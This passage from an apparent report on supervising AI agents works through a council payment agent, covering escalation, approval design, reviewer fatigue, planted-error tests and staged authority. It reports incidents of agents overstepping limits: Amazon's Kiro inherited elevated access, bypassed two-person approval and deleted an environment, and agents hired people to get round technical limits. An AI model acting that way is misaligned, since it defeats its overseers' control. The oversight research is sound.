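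Reviewers also block some good payments. If the clerk wrongly holds 1% of them, and each hold costs the council $50 in late fees and letters, that adds about 50 cents to the cost of a review and raises the $1,500 threshold to about $1,625.

### What the cost rule leaves out

The rule compares sums of money, so it can't account for rights. Reviewing the cleaner's $600 invoice would cost $6 and prevent $2.40 of expected loss. Even so, the council has to provide the review if the law entitles her to human intervention. It also has to pass a decision to an officer if a statute reserves it for one, because the decision may otherwise be invalid. The council may keep other choices for people on political grounds, such as whether to stop buying from a firm accused of using forced labour.

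The rule is also hard to apply to rare catastrophes. Suppose one action in a million would cost the council $2 million. At d = 0.8, reviewing an action prevents $1.60 of expected loss, so the review costs more than it saves. But to show with 95% confidence that the chance is so small, the council would need about 3 million actions without such a failure, which would take 120 years at 25,000 payments a year. The rule also treats one loss of $2 million as equal to 2 million losses of $1, although only the single large loss might close a library. Fixed limits in the payment system protect against such losses better than review by a clerk who will probably never see one.

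The rule also treats each error as separate. Suppose the agent misreads a tax rule and overpays 400 invoices by $200 each. At the usual error rate, the formula values a check on any one of them at 80 cents, but a clerk who spots the fault on the first invoice could save the council nearly $80,000. This is a good reason to check a random sample of small payments as well as the large ones. The reviewer can also make the same error as the agent. If an accomplice at the depot has recorded a delivery that never happened, the clerk sees the same false record as the agent and has almost no chance of catching the fraud, however careful she is.

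### Scales of autonomy

Designers often describe the division of work between people and machines with a numbered scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the best-known one. Its ten levels run from 1, where the person does everything, to 10, where the computer acts and ignores the person. The middle levels matter most for escalation. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time, and at level 7 it acts and then reports.

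Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels of automation more seriously than expected. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a system's work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They also stressed that automation changes what people do and doesn't merely replace them. The council's clerk, for example, used to match invoices and now mostly judges the unusual ones.

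Newer scales for AI agents measure other things:

| Scale | What sets the level | Lowest level | Highest level | Where the payment agent fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | How person and computer share a decision | The person does everything | The computer ignores the person | Level 7 for routine payments |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | The same, for each of four functions | As above | As above | High for gathering invoices, lower for choosing what to do with odd ones |
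| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Operator | Observer | Approver |
| Shajari | What the agent may bring about | Observe only (A0) | Act and delegate to others (A4) | A3, acting within limits, or A4 if it uses a document reader |

In Feng and colleagues' scale, a person's role also determines how they can intervene. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval, and an observer has only an emergency off switch.

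The scales are easy to confuse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several, including one that runs from a system that automates a single task to one that performs all tasks without oversight. Another calls its second level "AI as a consultant", meaning that the AI helps only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' third level, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. A supplier who told the council that its product worked "at consultant level" could mean either arrangement.

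Even a well-defined level won't suit every action in a workflow. The payment agent can read invoices and pay a matched $300 bill on its own, but it needs a clerk to approve the Danish transfer and may never change bank details. If the council put everything at Shajari's A2, where each consequential action needs approval, it would spend $600 a day on reviews, and at A3 the Danish transfer would go out unchecked.

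IMDA describes finer settings in Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy. By default, the agent can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which lasts for one session. Approval for a command can last for a whole project, but the agent may have to ask again if a later command looks suspicious, even if it resembles one the user has allowed. The council could do the same by writing a level next to each action in the grant, with different levels for different amounts.

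Zhu and Cai object to any single scale of autonomy because it hides how long an agent's authority lasts and how directly its actions affect the world. A single scale is still useful for sorting a long register of agents, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses Feng and colleagues' levels this way, with stricter governance at higher levels. But even then an agent's level can mislead, because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that needs a simple approval for a risky action may be about as dangerous as one that needs none.

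### What the person receives

A request for a decision should let the clerk decide without repeating all the agent's work. For the roofing firm's invoice, it could look like this:

| Item | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Pay or hold invoice 4452, $4,600, due today |
| Reason for asking | The ten-day rule requires payment; the lawyers have asked for a hold |
| Evidence | Links to both instructions, the order and the delivery record |
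| If she pays | The council loses its hold over the firm and may not get the money back |
| If she holds | A late fee of $15 a day from tomorrow |
| Done so far | No payment and no promise to the supplier |
| Choices | Pay, hold, pay part, or take over the case |
| Reply by | Noon tomorrow; until someone decides, the invoice stays on hold |

IMDA recommends keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. It also suggests matching how the person responds to the kind of decision. A clerk can approve or reject a simple action, but she may need to edit a plan before it goes ahead. For a high-risk action, the council could require her to write down her reasons.

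The payment system should fill in the request's amounts, dates and links from the council's records. If the agent writes the whole request, it will present any misreading of the invoice to the clerk as fact. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, so a persuasive explanation shouldn't replace the evidence.

A request should go to a named role with the authority and knowledge to decide it, and a deputy should cover absences. The senior payments clerk can approve a payment, but she can't settle a dispute between the lawyers and the finance department, so this request should probably go to the head of finance, with a copy to the lawyers. The parks officer who ordered the swings shouldn't approve the transfer for them, because a dishonest officer would be approving his own fraud. The cleaner's complaint should go to someone other than the clerk who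 told the agent to hold her invoice.

How long the agent waits for an answer should depend on how much harm the delay would do. Delaying the roofing invoice costs $15 a day, so the agent can wait until noon tomorrow before passing it to a deputy. If a contractor won't switch the heating back on in a care home until someone approves his bill, the agent should phone someone within minutes. While the roofing invoice is on hold, the agent can keep working on other suppliers' invoices, but it should hold any others from the roofing firm because the same conflict applies to them.

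### When nobody answers

IMDA recommends that the system refuse an action by default when the people who supervise it are unreachable. At level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's automation scale, the action instead goes ahead unless someone objects in time, which suits actions that are easy to undo. For example, an agent could tell a clerk that it will file an invoice under a different budget heading at 5 p.m. unless she objects. If she sees the message too late, she can move the invoice back the following week.

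Silence shouldn't count as consent to an irreversible act, because it doesn't show that anyone has considered the request. The clerk may agree, but she may also be ill, or the message may be in her junk folder. Suppose the agent escalates ten payments a day and the clerk fails to open one request in 20. If silence counted as consent, a payment that the council wanted checked would go out unexamined every two days on average. A fraudster could also exploit the rule by sending an invoice on the afternoon before a public holiday, when the clerk is less likely to see the request.

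An agent should not treat silence as consent, even though failing to act can also do irreversible harm. If a council's insurance lapses on Friday unless the agent pays the premium, an unanswered request on Thursday could leave the council uninsured when a school burns down on Saturday. Because the council can foresee the renewal date, it can authorise the agent in advance to pay premiums on listed policies, up to last year's amount plus 5%. The agent then acts on a decision somebody made instead of inferring one from the lack of a reply. For cases that nobody foresaw, the agent should send the request to a second and a third person before the deadline, and the council should count every unanswered request as a failure of its own staffing.

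### How control returns to the agent

An approval should cover only the invoice, amount and bank account that the clerk saw, and the payment system still has to run its usual checks when the money goes out.

If the clerk takes over the case, the payment system should lock the agent out of the invoice, or she and the agent may both pay it. Engineers at MIT had a similar problem in the late 1970s with a robot arm that a computer and a human operator took turns controlling. When the operator took over, the control stick and the arm could be in different positions, so the system had a separate takeover state for removing the mismatch. The operator could then put the arm on standby or let the computer's program continue. The clerk similarly needs a list of the messages the agent has sent and the money it has reserved. When she finishes, she needs a step in which she records what she did and either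 hands the invoice back to the agent or closes it.

One answer may also affect earlier work. If the clerk rules that a supplier's prices already include tax, the agent may have overpaid six of that supplier's previous bills. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent should handle a correction that leads to a series of others. Here, the agent should list the six bills for the clerk and take no further action on them, since it has no authority to claim money back.

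### A common pattern without a general protocol

The council will have to design much of this itself. Zhu and Cai, who covered literature up to 31 August 2026, describe agents in practical systems repeatedly turning to people for missing information, approvals, passwords or judgements, which they call a pattern of escalation. They found no general protocol for recruiting, paying, prioritising and verifying human work across institutions. They critically reviewed selected work rather than searching systematically, so their review can't show how common each practice is or rule out a protocol they missed.

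Existing systems provide parts of a protocol for passing decisions to a person. The Model Context Protocol lets a server ask a user for structured information partway through a task, and the user can accept, reject or cancel. Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, has an "input-required" state that lets a task pause and continue under the same reference once the answer arrives. Magentic-UI, a research prototype, adds joint planning and approval of individual actions, but Zhu and Cai note that its tests don't show whether such close supervision stays effective over long periods or under heavy workloads. Whichever system it used, the council would still have to decide who may answer on its behalf and what happens if nobody has answered by noon tomorrow.

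Agents can also turn to people who have no authority to decide anything. On a marketplace called RentAHuman, an agent can advertise a task, choose an applicant, inspect the evidence and release the payment. Zhu and Cai cite a February 2026 preprint that examined 303 tasks on the site and attributed 99 of them to channels that software uses. Its coders found credential fraud, impersonation and attempts to get around identity checks among the tasks. The preprint covers only one site at one time, but it suggests that an agent could get around its technical limits by hiring people. If the payment agent lacked a delivery record, it might hire a stranger to photograph the swings. The grant should forbid that, and the depot should confirm whether the swings were delivered.

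## Can people supervise a process that runs faster than they can check?

Suppose the payment agent escalates 15 of its 100 invoices a day, and a well-prepared request lets a clerk decide each case in six minutes instead of ten. She spends 90 minutes a day on them and has time for other work. If a shared office ran fifty such agents for fifty councils, the reviews would take

50 × 15 × 6 minutes = 4,500 minutes,

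or 75 hours a day. That would keep ten clerks busy for seven and a half hours each. A single clerk would have 36 seconds per case. To give her six minutes for each one, the office would have to cut the share of invoices it escalates from 15% to 1.5%.

On bad days, the checking workload is much higher than average. If a fault makes an agent send 20 unusual payments a minute for review, and each takes a clerk six minutes to check, every minute of the fault creates two hours of work. The office can hire more clerks or send fewer payments for review, but neither helps much unless clerks find the errors when they have the full six minutes.

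### What happens to attention

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Operators keep the tasks that designers couldn't automate, which are often the difficult ones, but lose the daily practice that built their skill. They also have to monitor a machine that designers installed because it does the job better than operators do. Bainbridge concluded that if a computer decides faster than a person can, or weighs more factors, operators can't check in real time whether it is following its rules and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

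People also tend to miss more the longer they monitor something. In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Rare errors are harder to find even in a short task. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target object, much as airport staff search bags. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. If one invoice in 200 is wrong, a clerk who checks all of them is searching for something rarer still. Good escalation rules help because a larger share of the invoices they send her are wrong.

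Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestions or to overlook what it fails to flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that usually told them when to respond. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without the aid.

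Research on automated driving measures how quickly people can take back control. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of just under three seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers take over without urgency, their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

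These studies mostly record when a driver acts, but a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is on the road. Similarly, a clerk who takes over a disputed invoice needs far longer to read its history than to press the button. Unlike a moving car, though, the invoice can stay on hold while she reads.

### What users of coding agents do

The largest published sets of usage data come from companies that sell coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

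Anthropic infers that many users approve by reflex. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove this on its own, since a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The rejected plans are better evidence that people can still object when they have something substantial to judge. But someone may reject a plan just because they have thought of a better one, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of scrutiny.

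An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, compared new and experienced users. According to a summary in jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, newcomers let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may be replacing step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in, though the figures don't measure whether they step in at the right moments. The study's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that the product asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the change may come from some users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

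*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. A clerk who sees only "Approve payment 4452?" also has too little information to judge the request.

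### Experiments with planted errors

Experimenters can tell careful approvals from careless ones by planting an error, because they know the right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The rejection rate was about 17% among testers who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

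Anthropic was comparing people with its own automated check, and the testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own code. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people, not from following the same people as they tired. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still miss more than half. At a 13.6% catch rate, the cost rule for reviews would not justify checking any ordinary invoice below the council's $5,000 cap.

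More time and a clearer task improve the results, but not enough. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

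Beginners resolved about 17% of the defects and advanced programmers about 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds for payments, the council should choose reviewers who know invoices well, even if they have never used an agent.

A better display may not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that searches the web. With the existing display, which listed every step, people working with the agent got a ticket-price comparison wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When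 they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, so a council can't judge its reviewers by asking them how sure they are. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022). He argues that people can't reliably do what such policies require, because they often accept bad advice, reject good advice and can't tell one from the other. He also argues that the policies themselves do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it acceptable to adopt a system that would otherwise seem too flawed to use, and lets the agency and the software's supplier shift responsibility to the reviewer.

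Suppose the finance committee is uneasy about an agent that gets one in 20 unusual invoices wrong, but approves it because a clerk will check those invoices. If she catches 14% of the errors, most of the risk remains, although the committee believes her checks have removed it. The committee might have rejected the agent if nobody had mentioned the clerk.

The planted-error experiments have since strengthened the first part of Green's argument. The second part is harder to test because it is a claim about how institutions behave. Baum and colleagues cite research by Faas and colleagues on how a person's presence can legitimise decisions that the person did not really control. Zhu and Cai similarly say it is a mistake to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

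Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review. Even on his evidence, a clerk who catches 39% of the errors is worth having if the payment system limits the damage from the rest. The dispute is about whether better design could raise that figure enough for an institution to rely on human review.

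### Which remedies have evidence behind them

One remedy is to ask people less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 cases, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system escalated everything, and 42% did when it escalated 64% of actions. Turan acknowledges that the result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, which he did not fit to real reviewers. Anthropic's testers did worse later in a session, which fits his general idea, but they were far from perfect even at the start.

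In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants without a software background each supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget. One group approved or denied every action. For another, an AI model let safe actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The last group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

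| How the system decided | Requests each person saw | Out-of-task requests that people approved | Out-of-task actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approved every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model chose what to refer | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Rules written in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The model referred ten of the 18 requests to people, including all seven for out-of-task actions. Yet people who saw only those ten blocked no more of the out-of-task actions than people who saw all 18. Eighteen requests are too few to tire anyone, so showing people fewer requests might help over a full working day. But fatigue can't be the whole problem if people approve nearly half of the out-of-task requests when they are fresh.

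Automated monitoring does better in the available tests when it blocks actions itself. Anthropic's check stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and the testers caught only six of those it missed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence, because Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random and a model graded the harm.

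Anthropic's experiment also used obviously dangerous commands, which the check was built to find. The company did not report how many safe commands the check would have blocked. A check on payments would face different problems, such as a false delivery record that looks genuine. Cursor's *auto review* reports that a similar check interrupts users in only about 7% of chats. Automation can therefore spare people's attention, but the low rate could also mean that the check lets too much through, so someone still has to examine a sample of the actions it passes.

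An institution can also plant errors as a regular test. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Later laboratory work by Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that feedback might also help people who oversee agents. Participants resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, though by then they had also had more practice. The effect of a single warning seems to fade quickly. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

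Published studies do not yet show whether regularly planting errors improves the supervision of AI agents at work. The council can still use planted errors to measure how often its clerks catch mistakes, provided the payment system cancels any planted invoice that a clerk approves. A precise measurement would take time, because a clerk who caught 16 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true rate anywhere between 56% and 94%.

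Override rates and response times are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A clerk who rejects 1% of invoices may be careless, or the agent may be good. If managers set a target for rejections, the clerk can meet it by rejecting good invoices. Response time is more informative at the extremes, since nobody can do a six-minute review in 36 seconds. Participants in the programming study spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, but they probably spent some of the extra time on the repair. Nobody appears to have tested whether tracking either measure makes people better at supervising agents.

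### Oversight before the action

Baum and colleagues accept that watching an agent has limits and argue that people must do more of the work of oversight before it acts. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. An agent's work is a stream of small actions, each of them mostly harmless, whose combined effect can be serious.
2. Approving every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent.
3. Reviewing overall patterns comes too late to prevent a harm that only the pattern reveals.
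4. A reviewer can judge a pattern only against some standard, and the agent can follow that standard only if someone has set it in advance.

They conclude that intervention during or after the work needs to be complemented by "anticipatory" steps before it starts. The principal first writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out purposes, boundaries, wider considerations and escalation triggers. The agent works within this agenda, and the principal then inspects what happened and revises it for the next round. The triggers still bring a person in during the work, under conditions the principal set beforehand.

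The fourth premise draws on a distinction between the immediate reasons for an action and the broader commitments behind it. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly but still fail to reflect its passenger's preference for safety over speed. Suppose the payment agent holds every invoice that lacks a detail, as its rules require. Over a month, small firms wait 25 days to be paid and large firms wait nine, because large firms have staff who fill in the forms properly. Each hold follows the rules, but the pattern conflicts with the council's promise to support small local businesses. When the head of finance sees this, she can add that promise to the agenda, along with a trigger that refers any small firm's invoice to a clerk after ten days on hold.

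The first two premises fit the payment agent well, but the third claims too much. If the agent overpays every invoice by 1% and an auditor notices after a month, the council has lost about $25,000 but can prevent the other 11 months of losses. Baum and colleagues themselves rely on reviewing patterns, because that is how the principal learns what to change. The fourth premise is more convincing, because without a stated commitment to small firms, the head of finance might have seen nothing wrong in the same figures.

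Some people already work this way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. The interviews show that the approach is practical, but they don't measure how well it works. Some of the developers also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Relying on tests that way would have missed every hidden defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

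Yan's experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of setting rules in advance, and the group that did so blocked the fewest out-of-task actions. This was mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions as each action came up. They denied only 66 of the 199 out-of-task requests they were asked about. Where they had chosen "allow" or "never", the rules blocked 31 of 46 out-of-task actions. The two sets of actions aren't strictly comparable, because participants chose which rule to apply to each category. The "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

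Yan's participants had only four broad categories and no chance to revise their rules after seeing the results, so the experiment doesn't test the full cycle that Baum and colleagues propose. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the first round of recruitment, although the original sample gave a similar result. Even so, the experiment exposes a likely weakness, which is that an agenda made up mostly of escalation triggers leaves the clerks with the same 75 hours of work. To reduce that work, the agenda has to include rules that settle cases, such as one saying that the agent may pay a small firm's invoice without a department code but never one without a delivery record.

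### The illusion of control

Baum and colleagues raise the most serious objection themselves. An agenda, an inspection log and a history of revisions look like control even if nobody exercises any. The council could show an auditor twelve pages of carefully written purposes and a signed inspection for every month, even if the person who signed had never opened the payment records. Green's complaint about the clerk who approves payments would then apply to the official who approves the paperwork.

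They reply that three features of their account make the illusion easier to recognise. The agenda has to state reasons and how they bear on one another, so an auditor can tell it from a bare checklist. Inspection means reading whole sequences of actions against that agenda, so storing the logs isn't enough. And the principal remains morally answerable for the outcome even if the paperwork is complete. They don't claim that these features prevent the illusion, and they add that an institution should put off using any system that can't support real oversight of this kind.

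This reply only partly succeeds. It gives an auditor something definite to look for, and the duty to delay deployment meets Green's complaint in principle, because ineffective oversight could no longer be used to justify deploying a faulty system. But someone has to notice that the oversight is ineffective. Inspection is also human review, and an inspector who reads 2,000 finished payments is again looking for rare errors in tidy records. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An inspector has more time than a clerk with a queue and can choose what to sample, which may help, but the experiments so far haven't tested this.

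The institution that wants to use the agent would also decide whether its own oversight is good enough. Green's proposal is stronger here because it requires evidence and outside approval before deployment. Baum and colleagues want people affected by the agent to be able to challenge it, but they leave others to supply the legal standing and resources those people would need.

A better reply follows from their own theory, which says that an agent follows a reason only if its behaviour would change when the reason changed. They also suggest trying out draft agendas in simulation. In a copy of the payment system, the council could remove the line about small firms and see whether the agent treats those firms differently. It could also plant ten bad payments in the records that go to the inspector and count how many she finds. If the agent behaves the same with and without the line, or the inspector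 finds none of the ten, the council doesn't have the control its documents describe.

A council would have to adapt the approach in any case, because Baum and colleagues cover only a single person supervising one or more agents and exclude institutional principals. The council's finance committee writes the agenda, a clerk answers the escalations and an auditor inspects the results, so each could assume that another had noticed how long the small firms were waiting.

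## When should authority widen, shrink or expire?

The finance committee approved the payment agent's grant for six months. In that time the agent's software will change, and the council will learn how well the agent works. The committee can respond by widening the grant, narrowing it or letting it lapse. But the agent's authority can also grow without anyone deciding that it should.

### Growth without a decision

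Suppose the bank adds international transfers to the connection that the payment agent uses. The agent may pay any matched invoice, so its authority now covers transfers that nobody can reverse and that the committee never considered.

The agent's memory can have a similar effect. If a joiner explains by email that he bills benches as "timber seating", the agent may store this as a general rule and later apply it to other suppliers. An outsider's email has then changed how the agent interprets its scope. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, warn about agents that turn material from web pages, emails or tools into lasting rules.

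An agent can also use an old permission for a new purpose. In March an auditor asks the agent to compare an invoice for temporary staff with the payroll, and a technician gives it access to the payroll files. The audit ends in April, but nobody removes the access, and in June the agent opens the same files to settle a dispute about a cleaner's hours. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, uses the term "ghost execution" for actions that valid credentials still permit after their purpose has ended.

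Finally, the software supplier may replace the model. The new model will have the same login and limits, but the council won't have tested it.

Zhang and Zhang separate what an agent can do under a grant from what its task requires, because the two can change independently. If the council starts sending the agent invoices whose tax numbers have already been checked, the agent no longer needs access to the tax authority's website, and the council should remove that access. What the task requires can also change while the software stays the same, as when an agent finishes drafting a letter and the next step is to send it.

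### What the incident records contain

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. One kind, "overextension of delegated authority", occurs when permissions or decisions that users delegated for one purpose gradually extend to broader activities. It appeared in 44 incidents, about 6% of the total. The agent was acting largely on its own in 28 of them. In the other 16, a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions.

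The researchers searched 3,754 records in two public databases, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, for 98 named agent products, incidents tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They excluded 255 that involved no real agent, caused no actual failure or harm, or did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. One incident could count under several kinds of failure. They also checked a random 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 in all.

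One of the 44 incidents involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. While working on a bug in December 2025, it inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, and a cloud service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. In another incident, Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners made them private or deleted them.

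Kiro gained its excess authority in a single step, which a separate identity with narrower permissions would have prevented. Copilot kept its access too long, and its stored copies needed to expire when the owners withdrew access. The count of 44 is a poor guide to how common overextension is, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the databases hold only publicly reported cases. An agent that kept its payroll access for years and never misused it would not appear in them.

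### Widening authority by stages

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consulting firm Capgemini, recommends that agents start with conservative limits and earn wider ones. Before deployment, the organisation sets "promotion gates", which specify the evidence it will need before it widens the agent's authority. A named person who answers for the risk must then approve each expansion. The council's version could look like this:

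| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare payments for a clerk to confirm | Tests in a copy of the payment system |
| 2 | Pay matched invoices of up to $500 | 300 prepared payments without an error |
| 3 | Pay matched invoices of up to $5,000 | 3,000 payments without an error, and an audit that includes larger invoices |

The main argument for stages is that tests can't reproduce everything that happens in live use. At Stage 2 the council sees how the agent handles real suppliers, and clerks learn which invoices cause trouble, while each mistake costs at most $500. Without stages, the committee would have to choose between a broad grant it can't yet justify and a narrow one that leaves clerks confirming payments indefinitely.

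The playbook also asks organisations to show that the agent is useful, for example by saving time, and to compare the benefits with its running costs. An agent that makes no mistakes but saves no time shouldn't get more authority. The agent needs a new authorization after an incident, signs of drift, or a change of tool, purpose or context, and a person has to review each update. The playbook is based on workshops and interviews rather than a trial, and it lets each organisation set its own thresholds.

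### What 300 clean payments prove

Suppose a clerk checks 300 prepared payments and finds no errors. If the agent's true error rate were 1% and the payments were independent, the chance of such a record would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. With a higher error rate it would be smaller still. At 95% confidence, then, the record is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%. (A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean payments.) Over a year of 25,000 payments, 1% would mean 250 wrong payments, worth $300,000 at the average amount. A single error among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

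The agent needs only three working days to make 300 payments, and the result depends on assumptions that may not hold:

| What the record really contains | Highest failure rate compatible with it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 independent payments, and the clerk would have noticed every error | 1% of payments |
| The same payments, but the clerk notices only half of all errors | 2% of payments |
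| Invoices from 40 suppliers, where the agent gets each supplier either always right or always wrong | 7% of suppliers |
| Two international transfers among the 300 payments | 78% of international transfers |

The last row shows why a good overall record is weak evidence about rare cases. If one invoice in 150 needs an international transfer, 300 payments will include two on average, and an agent that usually mishandles them could still get both right. Raising the agent's limit from $500 to $5,000 carries the same problem, because small invoices are mostly for things like stationery, while large ones include building work with deposits and part-payments, which the agent has hardly seen. The council should test such cases separately, using made-up invoices if it doesn't have enough real ones.

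A clean record is also weak evidence that an agent is safe against fraud, because the record may not include any attacks. Zhang and Zhang point out that evidence that an agent is competent does not show that it resists planted instructions.

If the supplier replaces the model, the 300 payments show only what the old model did, so the council has to repeat its tests on the new one. It should keep the agent at Stage 1 until it has the results. This will sometimes hold back a better model, but only for as long as the tests take.

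### Authority that follows current evidence

Shajari proposes a system called Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization, which makes such adjustments continuously. The principal sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do under the grant. Below that ceiling, the agent's authority rises and falls with the evidence that currently supports it.

The system first selects the evidence it can use:

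E* = { e ∈ E : Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, X) }

E is all the available evidence, and E* is the part that counts now. To count, a piece of evidence, e, must be valid at time t and apply to X, the present state of the agent and its surroundings. The old model's test results are still valid but no longer apply, which shows why Shajari separates the two conditions. The selected evidence supports claims such as "this model matches invoices accurately", and the principal's policy determines how much authority those claims justify.

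With the committee's ceiling at $5,000, the council's policy might be:

| Evidence that counts now | Limit per payment |
|---|---|
| Tests of the current model, and an audit less than three months old | $5,000 |
| Tests of the current model, but no recent audit | $1,000 |
| No tests of the current model | None; the agent prepares payments for a clerk |

The system also numbers each version of the agent's authority. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets permission for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. The agent's trading limit is then reduced because of new evidence, which creates version 42. The gateway rejects the queued order because its permission is out of date. By contrast, if the council's account runs low, some payments will fail without any change to the agent's authority.

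Shajari built a prototype for trading and tested it with a simulated broker. In the tests, authority shrank and recovered as designed, and the gateway rejected out-of-date orders. These results are evidence that the program works as intended in one field, but they don't show that the method prevents harm. The system also responds only to changes that it detects and that someone has linked to the evidence. If the supplier replaced the model without telling the council, the limit would stay at $5,000.

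Zhang and Zhang use a similar ceiling and add a rule about which changes a grant may survive. If a change is not on the list, the system suspends the grant before the agent's next action, even if that action is small. They also prove that changes to the agent can't take it above the ceiling. For any action, the proof runs

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ current authority ⊆ ceiling,

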